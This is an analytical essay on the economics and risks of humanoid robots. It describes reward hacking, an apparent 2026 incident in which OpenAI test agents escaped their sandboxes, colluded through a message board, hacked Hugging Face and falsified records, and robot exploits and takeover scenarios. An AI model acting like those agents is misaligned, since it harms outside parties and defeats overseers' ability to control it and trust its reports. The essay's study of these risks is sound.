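Most of the larger hopes for humanoids start from a shortage of workers. In Japan, 29% of the population was 65 or older in 2024, and official projections put the shortfall of care workers at 570,000 by 2040, according to Eggleston and colleagues. Higher wages or more immigration might fill part of that gap. Care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% more than the average minimum wage of 902 yen. Robots could still help by reducing back pain, which is one reason carers leave.

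The Stanford Emerging Technology Review suggests that humanoids could help carers with lifting, mobility and delivering medicine. But it also places elder care and home service among the settings that demand the most dexterity and safety, far more than sorting packages or simple assembly. These are the jobs people most want humanoids to do, and they are therefore likely to be among the last that humanoids can do.

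Robots may take on dangerous work sooner. They already inspect industrial sites for gas leaks, though the review's example, Boston Dynamics' Spot, walks on four legs. (Armies hope to spare soldiers in a similar way.) Humanoid robots could plausibly help in disasters, because damaged buildings still have stairs, doors and valves made for people. A robot that falls in an evacuated building also endangers fewer bystanders than one that falls in a kitchen. But rubble is hard to walk on and no two disasters are alike, so success on a tidy production line is weak evidence that humanoids could do this work.

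Market forecasts vary widely. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, could generate $30 trillion in revenue. To reach that figure at $30,000 a robot, roughly the price MERICS gives for Optimus, Tesla would have to sell a billion of them. A Morgan Stanley forecast cited in the Stanford review estimates the world market for all humanoids at $5 trillion, a sixth of Musk's figure for Optimus alone, although the two figures may cover different periods.

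An estimate by Guotai Securities, a Chinese brokerage, is more useful because its assumptions are simple enough to check. MERICS reports that Guotai considers a humanoid commercially viable at 160,000 yuan. It assumes that a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and that a buyer wants the money back within two years. In general,

payback time = price of robot / (yearly cost of a worker × share of a worker's output that the robot replaces)

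Guotai's threshold implies that a robot replaces one whole worker and costs nothing to run. Chinese industrial humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. The table shows what happens at those prices if the robot is only half as productive as a person.

| Price (yuan) | Payback if it matches a worker | Payback if it does half the work |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 300,000 | 3.75 years | 7.5 years |
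| 500,000 | 6.25 years | 12.5 years |

A robot that worked two shifts a day would pay for itself twice as fast, which would cancel out the loss from working at half speed. Repairs, electricity and supervision would lengthen every payback period in the table. The forecast therefore depends heavily on reliability, and there is little published information about that from the pilots. The forecast also counts the saved wage as a gain, which is true for the factory but not for the worker who loses the job.

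### Is a human shape worth the cost?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. Brooks has built robots since the 1970s, including humanoids. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

His main argument concerns touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In a demonstration from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she takes about four times as long. Yet Figure and Tesla have announced plans to train humanoids largely on video of people at work, which doesn't record what the hands feel. Operators who train robots by remote control also usually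 feel little through the controls.

Deep learning has succeeded before without the inputs that people rely on. Language models, for example, learned to write without seeing or touching anything. Brooks responds that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all depended on ways of capturing and encoding data that engineers had already worked out. Engineers know how to record and replay sound and images, but they have no comparable tradition for touch.

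This is a good reason to doubt that video alone will be enough, but it doesn't show that robots need a human sense of touch. The woman with numb fingers had learned to light matches before they were numbed, and a machine that learned without touch might find other cues. Models controlling fixed arms have since inserted connectors and made coffee, which suggests that at least some delicate work is feasible. Brooks's account of what the training data lacks seems better supported than his prediction that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is over ten years away.

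His argument about falling is harder to answer. A humanoid keeps its balance by driving powerful motors, and when it falls, its metal legs can move fast enough to injure someone badly. The danger also grows quickly with size. If a robot is twice as large in every direction, its mass is 2³ = 8 times as great, and Brooks expects the energy needed to keep it balanced to rise at least as much. The energy released in a simple topple rises even faster:

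energy = mass × g × height of the centre of mass, so doubling the size gives 8 × 2 = 16 times the energy

The safety of standing beside a small humanoid is weak evidence that a full-sized one is safe. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized robot while it is walking, which rules out lifting a patient. Cutting the power doesn't solve the problem, because a two-legged robot without power may fall on someone nearby.

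Factories can put a barrier between the robot and human workers. A commenter on the essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, defends this as standard practice in robotics and expects safe operation outside the barrier within about two years. But a robot behind a barrier no longer shares a space with people, and a purpose-built machine might do the same job there for less.

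Specialised machines also have a cost advantage in repetitive work. Humanoids sold for an average of as much as $200,000 in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, but prices vary widely. MERICS puts Unitree's G1 at about €11,650 and Boston Dynamics' Atlas at €120,000 or more.

The case for the human shape is that one machine could do many jobs without anyone having to rebuild the workplace. Figure's chief executive contrasts a single humanoid that does millions of tasks with millions of different robots. If a humanoid costs H, and the specialised machines for the same n tasks cost s₁, s₂ and so on, the humanoid is cheaper when

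H < s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ + the cost of altering the building

This assumes that one humanoid has time for all n tasks and does them equally well. The right-hand side is small for a welding line, which repeats a few tasks thousands of times, and much larger for a home, which has many occasional tasks. The argument for humanoids is therefore strongest in homes, where the dangers of falling are also hardest to control.

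Arms that work at human height are useful for reaching shelves, beds and worktops. Legs matter mainly for stairs and uneven ground, and a robot can get around a nursing home built for wheelchairs without them. Brooks expects that within fifteen years most robots called humanoids will have wheels, and that many will have simple grippers instead of five-fingered hands. That seems a sensible compromise for care work, since a stable wheeled base would remove much of the danger of the robot falling while keeping most of its reach. A wheeled robot would be less useful to someone who lives up a flight of stairs.

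### What delay would cost

If robots can relieve a shortage of carers, holding them back leaves some people without care. Suppose that by 2040 robots could do the work of a tenth of Japan's 570,000 missing care workers. Custodial nursing homes in the study by Eggleston and colleagues had about 1.2 residents for every care worker or nurse, so

570,000 × 0.1 × 1.2 ≈ 68,000

On these assumptions, a year's delay in 2040 would leave about 68,000 people without care for a year. The tenth is a guess, and the result is directly proportional to it. The projected shortage also includes carers who visit people at home, where the ratio would be different. The calculation at least shows that caution can also harm people, although they are harder to identify than people injured by a robot.

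The harm from a delay depends on which robots it affects. Bed monitors and transfer aids account for much of the measured benefit so far, and a restriction on humanoids needn't apply to them. Keeping today's humanoids out of private homes for another year wouldn't deprive many people of care, because the robots can't yet do most of the work.

The larger loss would probably come from slower learning. Figure found the weakness in its robot's forearm by running the machine for months, and a care robot that works in 2040 will depend on many discoveries like it. Developers can make some of them in factory pilots, at little risk to the public. But a robot can't learn to lift a frail man out of bed by loading sheet metal, so at some point developers will have to test lifting with people.

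## What can go wrong when the system's own goals or judgement are bad?

A care robot could injure a patient even if nobody told it to and nobody hacked it. Its developers might have rewarded the wrong behaviour in training. It might have a sensible goal but misread the situation, or it might pursue a goal nobody gave it. Most of the evidence for these failures comes from software, including a serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026, so it matters how much of it applies to robots.

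### A goal specified wrongly

When developers train a system by reward, they write a rule that scores its behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not it is what the developers wanted. OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend.

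A tidying robot could do the same with toys. If it earns one point for each toy it puts in a box and ten more for clearing the floor, putting away twenty toys once earns 30 points. If the robot can handle sixty toys an hour, it can earn at least 60 points in that time by repeatedly tipping the box out and refilling it.

A parent would notice that within the hour. The error is harder to spot when the robot does the right job in a slightly wrong way. Suppose a robot carries dishes through a busy kitchen, and the real value of its work is

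value = v − c × v²

Here v is the robot's speed in metres per second. The first term represents the work done, and the second represents the danger to people nearby, which rises with the energy of a collision. The best speed is 1/(2c), so if the true value of c is 0.5, the robot should move at 1 metre per second. If the developers set c to 0.25, training will push the robot towards 2 metres per second, where a collision has four times the energy. By the true formula, the result is then 2 − 0.5 × 2² = 0, because the danger cancels out the benefit. The robot will deliver dishes early and seem to work well until somebody steps in its way.

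More capable systems find more elaborate hacks. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software package. The agent broke through its testing interface to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, it had asked whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." OpenAI also found that attempts to find hidden files and test the limits of the tools became more common during one training run, and that training then reinforced them. A badly designed score may therefore teach a system a general habit of looking for ways round the rules, which it can carry into tasks where the score is sensible.

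### A rule that misses the meaning of the situation

The humanoid that Perlo and colleagues imagine, which puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table, has done what somebody asked. The instruction was to put the glass on the table, and it didn't mention the slope because a person would have seen it. Milk stays level when a glass tilts, so on a slope of angle θ it rises up the lower side of a glass of radius r by

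rise = r × tan θ

A glass with a radius of 3.5 cm, filled with milk to half a centimetre below the rim, spills when tilted about 8 degrees. A programmer could add a rule about slopes, but that rule wouldn't help if the robot put the next glass on a hot stove or beside a sleeping cat.

Software can fail in the same way. An assistant told to delete duplicate files might delete the backups, because a backup is a duplicate. It would be following a clear instruction exactly, but missing the reason people keep two copies.

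Vision-language-action models depend less on explicit rules, and they have probably learned something about spilled milk from the text and pictures in their pretraining. But Perlo and colleagues warn that such a model may misidentify an object and then produce a plausible but unsafe plan around it. For example, a robot could mistake a bottle of bleach for milk and pour it. Perlo and colleagues also point to the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting a model trained in simulation to behave as intended in the physical world.

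Semantic safety is the kind of safety that depends on understanding what is in a scene. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduces a test of it called ASIMOV, after Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer whose robots obey a few abstract laws. Some parts of the benchmark use images, and the researchers tested several existing AI models on it to establish baselines.

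They also tried to improve the models' judgement with "robot constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language. Whereas Asimov started from general principles, Sermanet and colleagues had AI models generate undesirable situations, write rules to counter them, and condense the rules into a constitution. In a step called auto-amending, a model then revises the rules, usually making them more general. A rule against putting milk on a sloping table might become a rule against leaving anything where it could fall and hurt someone. The researchers report that amendments can raise a constitution's "alignment rate" on the benchmark, whether people or models wrote the rules.

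This seems a better approach than hoping that a few laws will cover everything, and people can at least read and criticise a written constitution. But general rules need interpretation, so the robot still has to recognise that this particular glass could fall. A robot also makes a great many decisions. If it faced 200 safety-relevant choices a day and got 99.9% of them right, the average time between mistakes would be

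1 / (200 × 0.001) = 5 days

Most of those mistakes would be harmless, but a benchmark score that sounds excellent may still be too low for a machine in someone's home.

Bad judgement also includes accepting instructions that a decent carer would refuse. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested language models as a robot's decision-maker, using roboticists' existing frameworks for connecting such models to robots. Some tests measured direct discrimination in everyday decisions, such as how close to come to a person, what facial expression to show, whom to rescue and how to help at home. Others measured whether the models could judge which instructions were safe. The models discriminated and accepted violent and unlawful instructions.

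The study followed earlier research in which a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. This error would be insulting in a chatbot, but in a robot that slows down only for what it classifies as human, it would make Black people more likely than others to be hit.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. HEARSAYBENCH, a 2026 test of models on everyday human rights, gives some reason for caution, because upgrades improved capability much more than avoidance of harm. Accepting an order in words is also easier than carrying it out physically. But the person giving the order can supply much of the plan the robot lacks, and then the robot's refusal may be the only protection.

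### An aim that nobody gave it: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

OpenAI had given the agents a set of tasks called ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill. In each task, an agent had to use a particular software weakness to retrieve hidden data, known as a flag, as proof of success. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to learn what its models could do. Each was supposed to work alone inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

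Some of the tasks were impossible, though ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended this. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 supplied 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Dividing the rate for unsolved tasks by the rate for the other 700 gives

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up. Agents that could do their work mostly had no reason to look for help.

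The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up an unauthorised message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 others had found it. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

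Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. They kept working because they had mistakenly concluded, from the published description of ExploitGym, that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags on the first day. The days of further work did not raise their scores.

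METR and OpenAI give slightly different accounts of the motive. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause. METR found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked in order to trick or tamper with it, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. Both may be right about different stages, because some agents were searching outside services for solutions before the main attack began. In either case, the agents pursued a passing score, while OpenAI wanted an accurate measurement of their skill.

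That makes the incident look like a wrongly specified goal on a large scale, but some of the behaviour went further. Several agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others stopped reasoning about their tasks altogether and collected passwords and access that might be useful to what some of them called the "swarm". The original instructions seem to contain no request for this.

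The agents also had some understanding of the limits they were crossing. During the attack, one wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," but reasoned that it still needed a solution. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A system can apparently recognise a rule but give it too little weight. If so, teaching it more rules won't help much.

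There is little sign of malice. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from Redwood Research, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Yet in about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. These falsifications were small tests, easy to notice and meant for the scorer, but they would still mislead anyone relying on the record to check on a system.

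The account of motives has weaknesses. It rests largely on chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works, which may not show everything that influences its behaviour. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

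OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and people could have caught it earlier. One of its teams had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant what that team had seen was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

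### Would a robot behave like this?

The old woman's robot might have to get her to take a pill every evening, and be scored on whether its log shows that she took it. If the bottle were empty one evening, a robot that behaved like OpenAI's agents might log the pill as taken anyway, let itself into a neighbour's flat to look for more, or get the other robots on the street to help.

The conditions that produced the incident could also occur in a home. Developers already train some robot models by trial and reward, and some household tasks are impossible, such as finding a pair of glasses that someone left on the bus. A robot that has no acceptable way to report failure has the same problem as an agent with an impossible task. Vermeer and colleagues argue that the consequences of losing control of an AI agent would be more serious if the agent had a body. Their argument concerns possible future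 robots run by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can.

Today's robots are much less able to carry out such a scheme. OpenAI found that the agents behind the incident used an extraordinary amount of reasoning and kept going for days. Most vision-language-action models plan actions in short chunks and lack memory, so a robot running one could damage property but couldn't plan a burglary. This protection will probably weaken as developers add memory and use reasoning models to direct the models that move the arms.

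Robots are also fewer, slower and easier to see. A rough formula helps to compare them with software agents:

damage = number of machines × actions per hour × hours until someone stops them × average harm per action

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for its ExploitGym experiments, and the small minority that joined the message board sent more than 500 messages and files an hour. By comparison, makers shipped only about 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. To take something from the flat across the street, a robot has to walk there, and the neighbours can see it. These limits on robots keep the first three numbers down.

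The last number can be much larger for a robot. OpenAI could rebuild its systems and replace stolen passwords, but a ninety-year-old with a broken hip may never walk again. Visibility is little help against a shove that takes half a second, and none when the only person in the room is the one in danger. It also helps only if people understand what they see. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May but didn't realize what it meant.

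For the next few years, long, patient misbehaviour seems less dangerous in robots than in software. Sudden misjudgement seems more dangerous in robots, because a person can question a chatbot's answer that confuses bleach with milk but may not have time to stop a robot that makes the same mistake. A developer with limited time to make a home robot safer should probably spend more of it on misjudgements like the tilted table than on long-term scheming. That advice would change if models like the ones in OpenAI's test began directing robots for hours without supervision.

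AI agents that can break into a company's servers could in principle break into a robot maker's and take over its robots, without a criminal directing the attack.

### Accidents and the off switch

A robot with good aims and good judgement can still fall on someone. Cutting the power is the obvious way to stop a dangerous machine, and it works well for a welding arm. The arm stops roughly where it was because bolts hold it to the floor and brakes hold its joints.

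A walking humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall. During a normal stride, its centre of mass moves outside the area its feet cover, and it must place the next foot in time to catch itself, which it can't do without power.

The fall is quick. If the robot topples like a stiff rod of height L, its tilt after t seconds is roughly

tilt = starting tilt × cosh(kt), where k = √(3g / 2L)

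The function cosh starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, k is about 2.9 per second, so a lean of 3 degrees becomes a lean of 30 degrees in about one second. The top of the robot's head reaches the floor at √(3gL), or about 7 metres per second. If the robot weighs 60 kg, the fall releases

60 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.85 m ≈ 500 joules

A real robot's knees would probably buckle, so it would land differently, but it would still come down.

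The alternatives to cutting the power also have drawbacks. If the joints lock in mid-stride, the robot topples. Having it crouch or sit before it switches off is much better, but this requires working sensors, motors and software, any of which may be the part that has failed. A robot carrying a patient also has to put him down first, because cutting the power would drop him and locking the joints would leave him hanging in its arms. A humanoid's stop button therefore has to start a manoeuvre, and somebody has to show that the manoeuvre works when other parts of the robot have failed. Safety standards for walking robots will have to specify what evidence is sufficient.

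Injury statistics offer limited guidance because the findings conflict and none are about humanoids. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of industrial injuries increasing after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, while the European evidence in Stanford's review shows accidents falling where firms adopted industrial robots. The difference may depend on whether the robots take over dangerous jobs or work alongside people.

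On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns. He also claims that it rejected several of his proposals because it was in a hurry to bring a humanoid to market.

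Thubron describes more of the allegations in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, a report for the website TechSpot. Gruendel says he warned the chief executive and chief engineer that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash about 6 mm (a quarter of an inch) deep in a steel refrigerator door. He had prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors, and he alleges that the company "gutted" it in the same month that it closed a large funding round. The robot whose strength he describes is the Figure 02, according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint. BMW used the same model in its pilot.

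Figure AI says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false. It has promised to discredit them in court. Gruendel has asked for damages and a jury trial. No ruling or settlement seems to have been reported by early October 2026, so his claims remain unproven.

Each side has an obvious interest in its own version. The claim about the robot's strength is the least surprising part, and the dispute over what the company did after its safety engineer warned it is more important. Figure has forecast that more than 200,000 of its robots will be working in factories and homes by 2029. The public would learn much more about the risk from the company's records of impact tests and malfunctions than from either side's statements, and a trial might make some of those records public.

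## What can go wrong when the wrong people control the robots?

A robot with good goals and working parts can still do harm if the wrong person gives it orders. Several parties can instruct a connected robot without hacking it, though hackers are the usual fear.

### Who can give a robot orders?

The old woman in the flat owns her care robot, so she and anyone she authorises, such as her grandson, can instruct it. He could use its cameras to check that she has eaten or to watch her without her knowledge, and its hands to bring her keys or take them away. The robot might refuse the harmful orders, but Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that people can use prompts to bypass the restrictions on robots controlled by language models.

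If the maker offers teleoperation, a remote operator can see through the robot's cameras and move its arms directly. The operator's commands may bypass the AI model, in which case the model's good values can't prevent harm.

The manufacturer can change the software on every robot of a model by sending an update. An update could make the robots record more, or remove a limit on how hard they grip, and most owners would have no way of telling. A government with power over the manufacturer could order it to send such an update or to hand over what the robots have recorded.

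An intruder gains the powers of whoever they impersonate. Someone who steals the grandson's password controls one robot, while someone who breaks into the manufacturer's servers might control all of them.

### Spying is easier than attacking

The cameras and microphones that a household robot needs for its work can also be used to spy on the household. Perlo and colleagues point out that a robot carries its sensors around with it, whereas a security camera watches one fixed place. They warn that people inside governments or companies could tap the data from these sensors, follow someone's movements day and night, and use what they learn to suppress dissent. The owner can't cover the robot's cameras without stopping it from doing its job.

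There is already a dispute about how much data one humanoid, the G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, sends to outside servers. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that it sent data from its sensors and software every 300 seconds without telling the operator. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of research on robot dogs, describes the data as including joint positions, battery levels and repeated audio recordings.

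Unitree says that it collects no private or sensitive data without the user's authorisation, according to PC Gamer. The dispute may partly be about what counts as authorisation. Mayoral-Vilches also founded a robot security company, so he benefits when people worry about robot security. But he and his co-authors wrote that the G1's security was the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, so their paper is harder to dismiss as an attack on one manufacturer.

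Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller and found that he could also access about 7,000 others and their camera feeds, according to Gadget Flow's *The DJI robot vacuum hack that let someone peek into 7,000 homes*. DJI paid him $30,000 and issued fixes, but it didn't fix every flaw at once.

In 2026 another researcher found a flaw that let the owner of one Shark vacuum send commands to others. He saw more than 1.5 million Shark devices in one day, and about 673,000 of them replied in a way that suggested they might accept such commands, according to Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* (2026). He tried the attack only on vacuums he had bought, so these figures measure how many machines might have been exposed. The manufacturer had fixed the problem on its own servers by 20 July, according to Modern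 Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a round-up on a British robotics news site. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

### How secure are today's robots?

In September 2025, security researchers published a flaw that let someone nearby take complete control of four Unitree models, two humanoids and two robot dogs. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. The researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, said that a compromised robot could infect others within wireless range. The Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE rates the flaw's severity at 7.3, or "high", in its entry *CVE-2025-35027*.

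Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs share much of their software and use the same online services, so one flaw could affect four models. Sharing saves the company money, but someone who finds a weakness in a fairly cheap robot dog may be able to use it against a humanoid.

Unitree's first response was poor. Makris and Finisterre contacted the company in May 2025, and it stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. The researchers had also tried to warn Nottinghamshire Police, which was testing one of the affected robot dogs, but they say the force ignored them.

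Unitree responded better the following year, when Olivier Laflamme found two more ways to take over a G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company fixed the part of the problem on its own servers within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. Repairing the robots took longer. When Laflamme published his findings on 27 August, nobody had publicly confirmed a fix for the robot's software, according to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026). Unitree released an update five days later that reportedly blocks the attack, though Modern Robotics notes that Laflamme hadn't checked it.

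Laflamme warns that an intruder could use the G1 to watch and listen to people, or switch off the software that keeps it from bumping into them. The robot weighs about 40 kg, which is heavy enough to injure a toddler.

Both attacks started from within wireless range, but keeping a robot in a locked building may not protect it if it is online. Qu, Xu and Xiao say in *Skynet Starter Kit* that they used a flaw in Unitree's online service to take over any G1 connected to the internet.

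Other manufacturers' robots have had security flaws too. Universal Robots released a fix for a critical flaw in its factory arms, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety*. Spanish researchers found three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog from Ghost Robotics that armed forces use. One could let an attacker lock out the real operator, who might then be unable to stop the robot. INCIBE's notice on the Vision 60 listed no fix, according to Modern Robotics.

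The best overall figures on robot security flaws come from a public database that a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched in December 2026. Of its 255 records on robots, 49.8% had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of those on AI software. Companies may have fixed some of the other robot flaws without announcing it, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. The group judged that 31.8% of the robot flaws could have serious effects on physical safety.

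This evidence does not allow a fair ranking of manufacturers by security. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* finds stark differences between them and singles out Unitree's flaws, but Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. A humanoid that outsiders cannot buy will have few published flaws even if it is insecure.

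### RAND's "robotics insider threat"

An employee with a pass can do damage that a burglar can't, because the guard has already let the employee in. Vermeer and colleagues use the same idea for robots. A hijacked care robot is already in the bedroom, and a hijacked delivery robot is already in the depot. They call this a "robotics insider threat" and set out what different attackers might do with it:

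| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency that combines people, AI and robots | General warfare that combines all three |
| Organised group | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
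| Individual | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | A mass-casualty event | None listed |

A robot would appeal to an individual who wants to threaten someone from out of reach and perhaps anonymously. People already receive anonymous threats online, and Vermeer and colleagues worry that someone could one day hire an AI agent to carry out such threats. Groups could do the same repeatedly, and states could do it on a scale that no police force could handle.

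The table ranks possible harms but doesn't give their probabilities. Its worst entries depend on artificial general intelligence, which doesn't exist yet by the paper's definition. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when it might exist. They still expect robots to do more good than harm in most contexts.

They warn that millions of robots, including driverless cars, drones and household robots such as vacuums, may be one software update away from serving an adversary. Few of these robots are humanoids so far, and an update can't add hardware, such as hands, to a vacuum. Their examples of the largest attacks rely heavily on vehicles and drones, which can carry more and move faster than a humanoid.

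They worry most about robots that would combine mobility, skilled hands and an onboard computer powerful enough to run a very capable AI model. Without that computer, an attacker would have to run the model elsewhere and send commands over a network, and the owner could then stop the robot by disconnecting it.

Vermeer and colleagues assume that advanced AI would make hacking easier, and this part of the scenario has arrived before the rest. The agents that broke into Hugging Face have already shown considerable skill at hacking. Modern Robotics also reports that when researchers at the AI company Anthropic just asked its Claude models to examine a body of code, the models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs without hints.

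Vermeer and colleagues also expect the danger to grow if Chinese firms become major suppliers of robots to the United States, because China could then have many potential insiders there. Senator Tom Cotton's office claims in *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans’ Data from Foreign Adversaries* (2026) that advanced Chinese robots contain backdoors (hidden ways in), but the announcement gives no evidence.

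The published findings show that some Chinese robots had serious flaws and sent data abroad, but not that anyone put the flaws there deliberately. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he couldn't tell whether the flaws were deliberate or the result of sloppy work, and he considered both equally bad. The question may not matter much to a state that can give orders to the manufacturer, since it could already get access to the robots through the ordinary update system. The same would be true of robots from any country whose government can compel its companies.

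### One flaw in a million robots

Suppose a country has a million care robots, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the average number a year is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

Now suppose that the robots never fail separately, but that there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that one shared flaw makes them all fail together. The average is the same:

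1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10

An insurer who looked only at the average would see no difference between the two fleets. The years themselves would look very different.

| | Average failures a year | Chance of a year with none | A bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 | Perhaps 20 scattered failures |
| One shared flaw | 10 | 99.999% | 1,000,000 failures at once |

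Two risks can injure the same number of people on average, yet one can do more harm. Ambulances can reach ten people injured over a year, but not a million injured in one evening, so many people would go without help they would otherwise have received.

Engineers can also learn more from independent faults, because they have about ten cases a year to study and can repair the cause. A shared flaw may produce no cases to study for years. Even if the yearly chance of a common-mode failure were 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher than in the example, the fleet would have a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one. A clean safety record is therefore very poor evidence about common-mode failure, though it is good evidence about independent faults such as worn-out motors.

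A takeover makes the calculation worse because an attacker deliberately searches for shared flaws and chooses when to exploit them. Such attacks have no stable yearly probability that anyone could estimate from past data.

Driverless taxis have already had accidental common-mode failures. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries, but some passengers spent nearly two hours in the taxis. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article, 80 to 100 taxis stopped and other drivers rear-ended several of them.

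凤凰网科技 attributes the failure to a lost connection with Baidu's servers. Each car followed its "minimum-risk" rule and stopped where it was. Stopping may be sensible for one car on a quiet street, but it was dangerous when dozens of cars did so at once on the city's ring roads. The service was still suspended more than three months later. A draft national standard would require driverless cars to handle a lost connection by themselves.

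San Francisco had a larger case on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city. More than 1,500 driverless taxis from the American company Waymo stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve them by hand at least 63 times, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a page from the county's transport authority (SFCTA). The cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they could also send Waymo a request to confirm that this was safe. They sent so many requests that Waymo couldn't keep up, the company said in a statement reported by Smart Cities Dive.

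Human supervision was meant to be a safeguard, but it failed because every Waymo car needed it at the same moment. A company with one person on call for every hundred care robots could face the same problem in a power cut. Waymo responded by updating its whole fleet. The ability to update every machine at once lets a company repair a shared flaw quickly, but it is also what an attacker would most want to control.

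### How likely is a mass takeover?

No one is known to have hijacked a large number of humanoids to hurt people. The demonstrations so far involve a few machines, usually ones the researchers owned or had permission to test. Laflamme, for example, showed an infection passing between two robots in one room.

TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* argues that real-world spread depends on how owners have configured their robots, whether they install fixes and how they run the machines. A rough formula shows why the setting matters so much:

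new infections per infected robot = robots within range × chance that each attempt succeeds

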